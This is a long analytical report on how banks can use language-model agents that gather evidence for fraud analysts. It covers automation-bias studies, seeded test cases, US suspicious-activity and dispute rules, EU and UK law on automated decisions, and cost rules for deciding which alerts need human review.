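Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, three of which are fraudulent. She misses one fraud, which costs $300, and refuses two genuine customers, which costs $80 each. The total is $460 out of a possible $6,800, so her regret is 6.8%. Approving everything would have cost $900 (13.2%), and refusing everything would have cost $1,360 (20%). The real analysts' regret was 8.9% to 9.5%, which suggests that they were worth having even though their accuracy was below 85%.

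With the same numbers, refusing an order is cheaper than approving it when 3*p* is greater than 0.8(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of fraud. That is true when *p* is above 21%, so an analyst who refuses only orders that are probably fraudulent will approve too many.

These cost figures are rough. The 50% is a guess, because the merchant's data could not show how many refused customers paid another way. If 30% of wrongly refused customers left for good, a wrong refusal would cost 1.4*v* and the cut-off would rise to 32%. A bank would need to use its own values and decide whether to count losses its customers bear.

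### Why the two experiments disagree

The score looked harmful in the first experiment and useful in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate is one reason, but simple reweighting doesn't remove the conflict. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have been lowest with the score, at about 72%, compared with about 77% with data only and 78% to 80% with explanations.

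The artificial sample may have changed how the analysts behaved, though. They were used to a queue in which about one order in seven is fraudulent. Half of the sample was fraudulent, but they refused only about a quarter of the sample's orders or fewer. They also could not escalate an order that puzzled them.

Chance could also explain the drop in frauds caught, from 35.9% to 25.0%, which amounts to about 11 orders. The fall in accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.08, below the threshold of 0.10 that Jesus and colleagues had chosen but above the more common 0.05. The second experiment was larger but had only about 75 frauds in each condition. Its analysts caught about eight fewer frauds with each real explanation than with the score alone, but the experiment was too small to show whether the explanations did harm or the difference was due to chance.

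Both experiments also ran their stages in the same order for everyone, so the effects of practice or boredom could be mistaken for effects of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues noticed that analysts were slowest with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, and think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations over time.

The study also had only three analysts, the merchant's whole available team, and in interviews they described quite different habits. One used explanations as pointers to data worth checking, one stopped reading them when they made no sense, and one checked them carefully. Three other analysts might have produced different averages.

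The second experiment is the better guide because its queue and choices were closer to real work. But in both experiments, the analysts already had all the evidence on one screen, and the explanations only pointed back to it. An evidence-gathering agent can give a bank's analyst a fact she didn't have, such as Monday's change of phone number. That could help where explanations of a score did not, or it could make her trust the rest of the file too much.

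### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. If the Reyes agent had stopped after its first query and written "probably genuine", an analyst who released the $4,800 because of that would have made this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst makes this error if the file doesn't mention whether the thief's phone has logged in to other accounts and so she never asks.

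*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 crowdworkers for errors of commission, in which people accept a machine's mistakes. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules of the task. An analyst might similarly notice that the agent had typed $4,800 as $8,400, but overlook that two logins on an old phone don't prove an impostor made Monday's call.

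Half of the participants had to correct any figure they rejected. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, including fewer wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias. It omits that these participants were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Participants who disliked AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference.

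The trial is large, but its results transfer poorly to fraud teams. The crowdworkers had no training in the subject and nothing at stake. Four of the seven figures that counted towards their results were wrong, and a fraud team would switch off an agent with that error rate within days. Every participant received suggestions, so the trial cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

A smaller experiment with pathologists is closer to fraud work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), the AI was wrong and so was an expert who had been right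 without it. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one.

So when the AI moved an expert's estimate across the cut-off, it did slightly more harm than good, though on average it brought estimates closer to the true percentage. Similarly, a fraud team's analysts could be better informed and still release a few sums of stolen money that they would have held without the AI.

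A bank can't apply the 7% figure to its own queue, because it is a share of all estimates and so depends on how often the AI was wrong. This AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. Also, no one did the second round without the AI's help, and experts disagree with their own earlier estimates fairly often in this task, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but with the countdown the resulting estimates were further from the truth and experts moved closer to the AI's figure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident using it relied on it more.

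Fraud analysts are probably less prone to automation bias than crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like their own, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The three studies that found bias in experts doing realistic work found much weaker signs of it. The studies are few and differ in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense.

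Fraud work has its own hazard because most alerts are false. At the hypothetical firm, an agent that called every alert a false alarm would be right 86% of the time but would miss the frauds, which make up the other 14%. An analyst who checks such an agent will usually find no mistake, and after a few weeks she may stop checking.

Analysts' confidence is a poor safeguard against this. Analysts escalate when they are unsure, and in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment the score alone cut escalations by more than half. A fluent case file could cut them further. Some of that reduction would save unnecessary work, but Sharma's agent wrote rationales for its wrong verdicts that were as coherent as those for its correct ones, so a file could remove an analyst's doubt without resolving the reason for it.

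Neither Beck and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues measured what happens when evidence is missing. Their participants could see the whole table or image. An analyst reading an agent's file sees only what the agent retrieved, so missing evidence could well be the larger risk, but how often agents omit evidence is unknown.

### No trial yet of fraud analysts with an agent's file

No published trial appears to measure whether fraud analysts make better decisions with a case file from a language-model agent. Gabani's survey lists controlled studies of reviewers' results among the evidence still missing. JD.com's live test did not check the experts' decisions, and the money-laundering investigators who rated Naik and colleagues' drafts gave only opinions. The three analysts who used the explanations in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* for a month also gave only opinions. They said the text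 let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. That is useful if the text is right, but it is also the stage at which a wrong text would do the most damage.

The closest thing to such a trial comes from securities regulation. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with 14 analysts at two provincial regulators, who looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Some used only their standard tools, while others also received machine-generated evidence reports. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and took 43.1% less time, with no significant difference in false accusations. They valued evidence on individual claims more than an overall verdict on a document.

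That result is impressive and supports giving analysts evidence they can check, but it comes from 14 people doing a different job. Supposedly, 92.9% of the analysts who had the reports found them useful. This is odd because 92.9% is 13 out of 14, and only some of the 14 should have had the reports. Either the analysts switched groups at some point or the percentage describes all 14.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match in daily use to an agent that prepares fraud cases for human analysts. Two researchers spent 14 months working as analysts in a university's security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts about possible computer intrusions. They built a read-only agent that queries the team's systems and drafts a report, and offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. When analysts used the agent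 on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time.

Banstola and colleagues believe analysts were willing to use the agent because they could easily verify its work. The agent laid out evidence the way an analyst would have, and later added a screenshot of each lookup. Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions to suit their own routines, and those who did trusted it more. A bank should adopt the screenshots before the personal instructions, because if every analyst's agent follows a different routine, two analysts may again start from different facts, the problem that FNBO's Dawson wanted automation to solve.

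The study doesn't show that the analysts decided well. Use was voluntary, there was no control group, and the comparison times came from the analysts' memories of working by hand. The high reuse rate is as ambiguous as JD.com's acceptance rate.

A bank could run the missing trial itself by giving analysts the agent's file on a random half of their alerts. If analysts catch 49% of frauds unaided, detecting a rise to 59% would take about 390 frauds in each half, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. At the hypothetical firm, where 13.8% of alerts are fraud, that means about 5,600 alerts, nearly the whole queue. The bank would also have to find out which of the payments that analysts blocked were fraudulent, which is hard because a legitimate customer who gives up after being blocked looks much like a thief. Having senior analysts investigate a random sample of blocked payments would be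 expensive but would help a lot.

### Remedies, and how much evidence they have

The simplest remedy is to have the analyst decide before she sees the agent's opinion. For the Reyes alert, the screen would first show the six results without the summary or the agent's interpretations. The analyst would record a provisional decision, then read the summary and interpretations and keep or change her answer. Bengio and colleagues report research in which making people think slowly and deliberately counteracted shortcuts such as fixing on the first suggestion. That research supports the remedy only indirectly. The extra step also takes time, which an instant payment may not allow.

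Recording an analyst's first answer also lets the bank count how often the agent changed the analyst's mind for the better and for the worse, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their 29 and 38 cases. This may be the more valuable benefit. If the good changes clearly outnumber the bad ones, the bank can show the agent's verdict earlier.

A bank could also withhold the agent's verdict from analysts. The two experiments with fraud analysts come closest to testing this, since their first stage withheld the score, but their results conflict. The securities regulators' preference for evidence on individual claims mildly supports withholding the verdict. But the agent would still choose what goes into the file, and five incriminating entries in a row amount to a verdict. Withholding makes sense for a new agent whose error rate is unknown, but it would deprive analysts of useful advice from an agent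 with a good record.

The evidence that showing analysts counter-evidence improves their decisions is weaker than one might expect. The red and green explanations showed analysts what pointed towards fraud and what pointed away from it, but they didn't help, probably because they contained nothing new. A note such as "The customer may have found her phone on Monday night" is more useful than a green bar next to "delivery address" because it gives the analyst something to ask about on the call. A bank that adds a section of counter-evidence should expect slower reviews and check that decisions improve enough to justify the extra time.

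Agreeing with the agent should take an analyst as much effort as disagreeing. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant extra typing, though their accuracy did not fall. A bank that asks analysts for a written reason when they overrule the agent should also ask for one when they follow it.

Seeded test cases are files containing a known mistake, which the bank slips into the ordinary queue. Bengio and colleagues mention similar exercises, called "reliance drills". A bank could take closed alerts, plant a wrong customer match or delete a decisive entry, and see who notices. At the hypothetical firm, seeding one test case per hundred alerts would mean 58 test cases and about 19 hours of work. If 50 of them contained a planted mistake and analysts caught 15, the true detection rate would probably lie between 19% and 44%. That range is precise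 enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank individual analysts. The bank should plant omissions as well as false statements, and keep the test cases disconnected from live payments.

Seeding may not make analysts more careful, and it could make them suspicious of correct files. But there is no other good way to measure automation bias in a particular team, because ordinary records show only that the analyst agreed with the agent. A bank that can adopt only one of these remedies should probably choose seeding, since it also shows whether the others work.

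Workload limits matter because managers decide how to use the time an agent saves. Suppose the agent cuts the work on an alert from 20 minutes to 12.5. If the firm then sets its target at 12.5 minutes, an analyst who opens the raw records falls behind. A target of 15 minutes would leave her 2.5 minutes per alert for checking, which adds up to about 240 hours over the queue.

The pathologists' countdown gives some support for such a margin. But other research on time pressure is mixed, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a ten-second timer is a crude imitation of a long queue. Hardly any public data link fraud analysts' pace to their accuracy, so *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, relies on assumptions. It assumes that a typical review takes six minutes, and that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of frauds in which a scammer persuades the customer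 to pay. A bank can check its own records for the pace at which its analysts start to miss more fraud.

### What analysts stop practising

Analysts who no longer gather evidence may get worse at it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of using it. This is a single before-and-after study of a visual skill, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions. Nobody seems to have measured whether fraud analysts lose skill in the same way.

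Some of the skills analysts would lose matter little. In Banstola and colleagues' security team, analysts spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting. An analyst who gets slower at this can relearn it in an afternoon.

Analysts' knowledge of what each system can and can't show is harder to replace. In the Reyes case, the agent first searched the call-centre notes with the wrong number. An analyst who has made that mistake will recognise it in the file, but one who has only read finished files has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. The same knowledge lets a team keep working when the agent is down and tell the engineers which searches to add.

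New analysts are therefore a bigger worry than experienced ones, because they may never learn the skills that experienced analysts are slowly losing. Banstola and colleagues' university team hires students partly to teach them the work, and it gave the agent only to analysts their managers judged experienced enough. A bank could similarly have recruits investigate alerts by hand for their first months.

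The bank could send everyone else a small random share of alerts without a file. If the hypothetical firm did this with 5% of its queue, analysts would work about 290 alerts by hand, which would take about 36 extra hours if the agent normally saves 7.5 minutes per alert. Analysts may resent doing work by hand that a machine can do faster. But these alerts would give the bank an ongoing comparison group, which most banks that use such agents do not seem to have.

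## Which decisions need a person

Analysts have limited time and spend some of it on exercises to stay in practice, so a bank has to choose which decisions they make. A decision may need a person because the law requires one, because the person has information or judgement that the software lacks, or because someone has to answer for the outcome. It helps to keep these reasons apart because a legal duty applies however good the agent is, while another tool can give the agent information it lacked. A manager can also answer for thousands of decisions without making any of them, as the head of a fraud team already does for every payment the classifier approves.

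| Decision | US law | What a person may add | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | No general duty to use a person | Can call the customer and notice if a scammer has coached her | Head of the fraud team |
| Block a payment | No general duty to use a person | Can find out how urgent the payment is | Head of the fraud team |
| Close an account | No general duty, but examiners look for criteria | Can see earlier suspicious activity reports and police requests | Senior manager |
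| Refuse a reimbursement claim | Bank must investigate reasonably and prove that the customer authorised the payment | Can ask the customer about evidence that points both ways | The bank, in a written explanation |
| File a suspicious activity report (SAR) | Examiners expect a person or committee to decide, with a narrow exception | Can see restricted records and judge ambiguous behaviour | The bank's compliance officer |

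Some of what a person adds depends on how the bank has chosen to limit the agent. For example, the agent can't call Reyes because the bank gave it no tool for that. Account closure is the clearest case. According to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, police sometimes want a suspicious account to stay open and should ask in writing. An agent that cannot see SARs shouldn't see these requests either, so it would recommend closing accounts without knowing whether police had asked to keep them open, which is one of the best reasons not to close them.

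### Suspicious activity reports

Under the federal rule, which appears in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide that it does.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

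Reyes's $4,800 transfer is just below the reporting threshold. But the rule counts attempted transactions and adds related ones together, so if the thief also tries to send the $1,200 payment discussed earlier, the total would be $6,000. A bank may also report smaller sums voluntarily.

The bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts that warrant it, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. According to the FFIEC manual, the period begins once the bank has reviewed the activity and has reason to suspect it, not when the alert appears. An agent makes that date harder to determine. If the agent writes "probably an account takeover" in the case file on Wednesday and nobody opens the file for three weeks, an examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect on Wednesday. The manual predates such agents, so a cautious bank would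 count from the day the file was ready.

The rule requires "every bank" to report and doesn't mention a human decision-maker, but supervisors expect one. The manual calls filing "an inherently subjective judgment" and describes sending findings to an individual or committee with authority to decide. The ABA Banking Journal (2021), a trade magazine for US bankers, advises that the officer responsible for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, should make the decision even when a business unit that knows the customer disagrees. Examiners mostly judge the bank's process, and should not criticise a single decision not to file unless the failure is significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

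In one documented exception, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, accepted a bank's plan to report possible structuring without manual investigation (*Interpretive Letter #1166*, 2019). Software would detect the pattern of cash transactions and write the report's narrative. The OCC reasoned that a series of transactions just under the reporting threshold can be an objective reason for suspicion, whereas activity that is out of character for a customer may need a person to look for an innocent explanation.

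The OCC accepted the plan because of its safeguards. Software removes an alert from the automatic route if the customer has an earlier SAR, a different type of alert or other risky activity around the same time. Another alert within 90 days triggers a manual review of the old and new transactions. After filing, staff review a sample of the reports and amend any that are deficient.

An account takeover doesn't fit this exception, because someone has to consider whether Reyes found her phone. The OCC also left questions about FinCEN's rules to FinCEN. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, does not withdraw the letter but adds that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. A bank that automates these filings too broadly will send the authorities reports that aren't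 required.

Under the same guidance, banks are not expected to document a decision not to file. A bank that uses an agent will still have a log of what the agent found, and should keep that log for testing. If the bank files, it must keep the supporting documents for five years and hand them over on request. The FFIEC manual defines these as all records that helped the bank decide, which would normally include the agent's case file and any mistakes in it.

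Confidentiality also covers whether a report exists. It binds the bank's staff and its "agents", which here means people or companies acting for the bank, probably including some software suppliers. The bank can still discuss the underlying facts, so an analyst can ask Reyes about the logins as long as they don't mention a report.

US policy is moving towards more automation. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that refers favourably to effective use of AI, according to *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Comments closed on 9 June, and a tracker by the accounting firm BDO still lists the rule as a proposal.

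### Disputed payments

Suppose the bank releases the $4,800 and Reyes later reports that she never sent it. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) summarises what the bank must then do under that Act and its implementing rule. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money, or 90 for some payments, such as debit-card purchases and transfers started abroad. If it can't show that Reyes authorised the transfer, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised and correct the error, subject to limits on her own liability.

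These duties make refunds much easier to automate than refusals. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a bank may refund a claim without investigating it. To refuse one, it must review the relevant information in its own records, including records beyond the payment instructions if they could help. It must also explain the refusal in writing and tell the customer she can request the documents it relied on. If the bank relied on the agent's case file, Reyes may get to read it, which is another reason to keep SARs out of the file.

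In the autumn of 2020, during a surge of fraud claims on prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits, Bank of America stopped investigating many of the claims. Its staff had previously compared locations, watched cash-machine footage or called the cardholder. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced these checks with an automated filter. If a claim matched any of three indicators, the bank refused it and, for most of the period, froze the account. The regulator found that the bank had refused about 188,000 claims based on the filter alone. Some people went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

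The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB fined it $100 million, and a parallel OCC order brought the total to $225 million (CFPB, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*). The CFPB's order also forbids the bank to refuse claims or freeze accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter, but this applies only to these benefit cards.

Under US law, Regulation E requires a reasonable investigation of a claim, but doesn't require that a person make the decision to refuse it. A filter with three indicators clearly failed that test. An agent that reads the login records, payment history and call notes does far more and might pass, but no regulator or court appears to have settled the question. Until one does, a bank would be unwise to let an agent refuse claims, because the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

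An internal presentation at Bank of America acknowledged that judging fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". If an agent can gather the records for each account in minutes, a bank will find it harder to justify shortcuts by arguing that a proper investigation was impractical.

Customers who were tricked into sending money themselves usually have no claim to a refund, so a customer whose money was stolen could lose her refund if an agent wrongly concludes that she sent it herself.

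### Automated decisions in Europe and the UK

The EU comes closer to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the customer explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law might authorise. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

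Many fraud decisions, such as holding a $40 payment for an hour, are probably too minor to need a person. Closing someone's only bank account probably does need one, because it could stop their wages from arriving. Blocking a $4,800 transfer might or might not need one, depending on what the money was for.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding about a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders, which then decided whether to grant loans. A company that sells fraud scores or agents' verdicts to European banks therefore can't assume that the GDPR's Article 22 applies only to the banks.

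The judgment was about one firm selling a score to another, so it does not directly settle how Article 22 applies to an agent and an analyst in the same bank. But its reasoning fits that case fairly well. If analysts block nearly every payment that the agent flags as fraudulent, the bank will struggle to show that its analysts make the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on amending the regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The current text applies until those negotiations finish.

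The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms automate most decisions that significantly affect customers, provided that they tell customers about the decision, let them respond, and let them obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A fraud agent can collect such data unintentionally, because payment records include payments to clinics and churches.

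The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on human oversight, but it excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from that category. The exclusion may no longer apply if lending staff start using the fraud case files to set credit limits, so banks have reason to monitor how staff use them. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records amendments from June 2026 that aim to simplify the Act's implementation.

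### What makes human involvement meaningful

The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. EU data-protection authorities set a similar standard in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Even a senior analyst doesn't meet that standard if she clicks "agree" on 200 files an hour, because she can't consider all the relevant data at that pace.

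An analyst on a fraud team has authority if she can release a payment the agent called fraudulent without asking her manager. To consider the relevant data, she must be able to open the raw records and, when the file is unclear, call the customer. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions. Wehmeyer argues that reviewers need to see what the agent used and how it reached its conclusions, or they will approve those conclusions without really checking them.

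He also recommends tracking how often people overrule the agent. This override rate is useful only alongside an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. If full investigations of a random sample find the agent wrong in 10% of cases, and analysts overrule it in 1%, they are correcting at most one in ten of its mistakes. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, since analysts may be overruling correct verdicts.

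A bank that can't give analysts enough time for a real review should stop recording the outcome as a human decision. In the EU and the UK, customers may have a right to be notified of an automated decision and to contest it, and they could lose both protections if the bank passes off a token review as a human decision.

### A rule for choosing what to review

Where the law leaves the choice open, as it mostly does for releasing and blocking payments, a bank can compare costs. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss if a fraud gets through, and *F* the cost of blocking a genuine payment. Without a review, software can release the payment, at an expected cost of *pL*, or block it, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. It should pick the cheaper option. A review costs *c* in staff time and leaves an expected loss *e*, because analysts make mistakes. The bank should therefore review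 an alert when

min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*F*) > *c* + *e*.

In these examples, *p* is 0.3 and *F* is $60.

| Payment | Release unreviewed | Block unreviewed | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800, with *c* = $15 and *e* = $20 | $1,440 | $42 | $35 | Review |
| $40, with *c* = $15 and *e* = $0 | $12 | $42 | $15 | Release |
| $40, with *c* = $7 and *e* = $2 | $12 | $42 | $9 | Review |

The $40 payment isn't worth reviewing for $15, even if the analyst never makes a mistake, but it would be at a low enough cost. An agent that gathers evidence could lower that cost and so lead a bank to review more alerts. If *e* is fixed, a payment merits review when *p* is between (*c* + *e*)/*L* and 1 − (*c* + *e*)/*F*. For the $40 payment, cutting the total cost of review from $15 to $9 widens that range from 38–75% to 23–85%.

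The saving needed is plausible. At $45 an hour, $15 pays for 20 minutes of an analyst's time and $7 pays for about nine. A cut of 35 to 40%, like the one Pindrop reports, would reduce the $15 cost to between $9 and $9.75. Adding $2 for *e* brings the total to between $11 and $11.75, which is still under $12.

The values of *e* are much harder to believe. If analysts miss a share *m* of frauds and wrongly block a share *w* of genuine payments, then *e* = *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*wF*. For the $4,800 transfer, an *e* of $20 means analysts miss no more than about one fraud in 70. The merchant's analysts described earlier missed about half of frauds. At that rate, *e* would be over $700, and the bank would lose less by blocking the transfer automatically. For the $40 payment, with the same analysts' error rates, *e* would be about $11, so review would save money only if it cost less than a dollar.

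Reviewing the large transfer could still be worthwhile for two reasons. A bank's analyst can phone Reyes on her old number, which should expose most account takeovers. The assumed $60 cost of a wrong block may also be far too low. If the payment is a deposit on a flat and blocking it would cost the customer $2,000, automatic blocking has an expected cost of $1,400. Review by analysts who miss half of the frauds and wrongly block 12% of genuine payments has an expected cost of about $900, so even their review would be better than automatic blocking.

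### What the rule leaves out

The result depends heavily on when the bank measures *p*. Before the agent starts, *p* is 0.3 and the rule sends Reyes's transfer to an analyst. After the agent finds the logins on her old phone, *p* is 0.93 and blocking without review has an expected cost of only $4.20, so under the rule, software would block the payment. Blocking it is probably right, but someone still has to tell Reyes that a stranger has changed her phone number. Using the later figure also lets the agent's findings determine which cases people see.

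The probabilities need to be calibrated too. If 45% of payments scored at 0.3 are fraudulent, blocking the $4,800 transfer has an expected cost of $33 and review is no longer worthwhile. Delay can also make review not worthwhile. At $20 for each genuine payment held up, the expected cost of review rises from $35 to $49. If the queue is full, *c* should also include the benefit of the review the analyst would otherwise have done.

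*L* depends on whose losses the bank counts. If the customer bears the loss from a scam, a bank that counts only its own money would set *L* close to zero. The rule would then never send such a payment to an analyst, even if the customer stood to lose her life savings. The bank should count the customer's loss, whether or not it has to refund her.

Using an average value of *F* can also be unfair. Consider a $40 payment with a fraud score of 0.8. Blocking it costs $12 on average, which is less than a $15 review, so software blocks it. Someone with a new account and small, irregular payments could score this highly and be blocked repeatedly without anyone looking at her case. The bank can check for this by comparing wrong blocks across groups of customers, and by sending every customer's second or third block to a person.

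Once criminals learn that nobody looks at $40 payments, they will send more of them, so analysts should review a random share of them regardless of the formula.

A bank also can't use the rule to decide whether to meet its legal duties. It must investigate a disputed payment even if the claim is small, and file a required suspicious activity report even if writing it costs more than the bank stands to lose.

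### The case for closing alerts automatically

There is a good argument for letting agents close alerts, since even an imperfect agent could improve on the current process. Software already decides most payments alone, including 85% of orders at the merchant in the experiments. Analysts miss many of the frauds they review. Honest customers wait in the queue, and some holds may expire before an analyst reaches them.

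Suppliers say their agents already handle most alerts. Castellum.AI claims that its Arbiter agent resolves about 95% of alerts and cuts review time by 83% (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). The figures come from the company's own tests and cover screening for sanctions, politically exposed people and bad press. Much of that work is ruling out people who merely share a name with someone on a list.

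A rate like this wouldn't carry over to the hypothetical firm's fraud queue. Closing 95% of its 5,795 alerts means closing about 5,505, but only 4,995 of them are false alarms. If the agent closed alerts only by releasing payments, it would release at least 510 of the 800 fraudulent payments. It could avoid this by blocking some payments, but then "resolved" would include both released and blocked payments, and the bank would need an error rate for each.

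Wehmeyer, who also sells automation, warns that a company can raise its automation rate while its decisions get worse. He worries most about an agent whose mistakes look correct. Managers see the automation rate every morning, but a complaint about a missed fraud may take weeks to arrive.

To decide which types of alert need a person, a bank should compare the agent with its analysts on the same type of alert. No such comparison seems to have been published for fraud. Agents may well be better at some types, and a bank that finds this in its own data shouldn't keep a worse human process for the sake of appearances. Until it has that data, it should automate only the closures it can justify without trusting the agent's judgement.

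### Which alerts software could close

The automatic route in the OCC's letter is a good model because it depends on fixed conditions and has several ways to return a case to a person. A similar route could work for some fraud alerts. The conditions below are illustrations, and a bank would need to test them on closed cases before using them.

| Alert | Automatic outcome | Conditions | What sends it to a person |
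|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat alert on a payment that an analyst has already cleared | Close | Same amount and payee | Any new login, device or contact change |
| Payment to a familiar payee | Release | Several undisputed payments over the past year, for similar amounts | New device, or changed contact or payee details |
| Small disputed payment | Refund | Below a set amount, and the first claim in a year | Repeated claims, or links to other claimants |
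| Payment after a login from a phone reported lost | Temporary block | Login record confirmed by software | Every case, before the hold expires |

Reyes's alert meets none of the conditions for release, since the payee and the phone are new and the contact details have just changed. The cap on refunds matters because criminals file false claims too, as many did during the surge at Bank of America.

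Ordinary software should check the conditions and close the alert, so the agent still has no power to release money. The agent's evidence can send an alert to an analyst, but it can never make one eligible for automatic closure. A thief who misleads the agent therefore gains nothing beyond what the fixed conditions already allow.

Suppose software closes 3,000 of the firm's alerts this way and 10 of them turn out to be frauds. Analysts save 1,000 hours, and the share of fraud in their remaining queue rises from 13.8% to about 28%, which should make it easier for them to stay attentive. Whether these gains justify missing 10 frauds depends on the size of the frauds, so the conditions for closing alerts should include a limit on the amount.

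Analysts should investigate a random sample of the automatic closures without knowing what the software decided. They should review part of the sample before the money leaves the account, while mistakes are still easy to correct. The bank could also adopt the OCC letter's 90-day condition and reopen a closed alert whenever the same customer triggers another one. It should decide in advance what error rate would end automatic closure, because managers will be reluctant to end it once they have budgeted for the savings.

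For now, people should decide whether to refuse a claim or close an account. The customer may lose a large sum or access to banking, and the evidence that would change the outcome often comes from her. Benton suggests that compliance staff test a sample of refused claims to confirm that employees reviewed all the relevant records. Such testing would be just as useful when an agent has prepared the file.

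### Who answers, and how a customer can appeal

A bank or insurer remains responsible for an agent's decisions even when an outside supplier provides the model, as Wehmeyer accepts. Inside the bank, each automatic route needs a named manager who sees the sample results and can switch the route off. That manager's bonus shouldn't depend on the automation rate. The officer who decides on SARs needs to be independent of the business lines for much the same reason.

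The analyst should answer for what she could reasonably have found. If the bank gives her three minutes and a file that omits the call-centre notes without warning, the person who set the target and approved the file's design bears more of the blame. Otherwise the bank would be employing her to take responsibility for software mistakes she had little chance of catching.

Customers also need a way to challenge decisions. When Bank of America froze benefit cards, its fraud filter saved investigators' time partly by making customers spend more of theirs. According to the CFPB, the bank generally told Californians with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment department. In August 2020, shortly before the freezes began, that department was resolving only 1% of its calls. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through politicians, lawyers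 or the media. Claimants who phoned the bank that autumn waited over an hour on average for the only team that could take a claim.

A useful appeal reaches someone at the bank who can reverse the decision, did not make it, and looks at the original records and anything the customer adds. It also has to be quick. A customer whose rent payment is blocked needs an answer the same day, while one whose claim is refused can wait longer if they have the money in the meantime.

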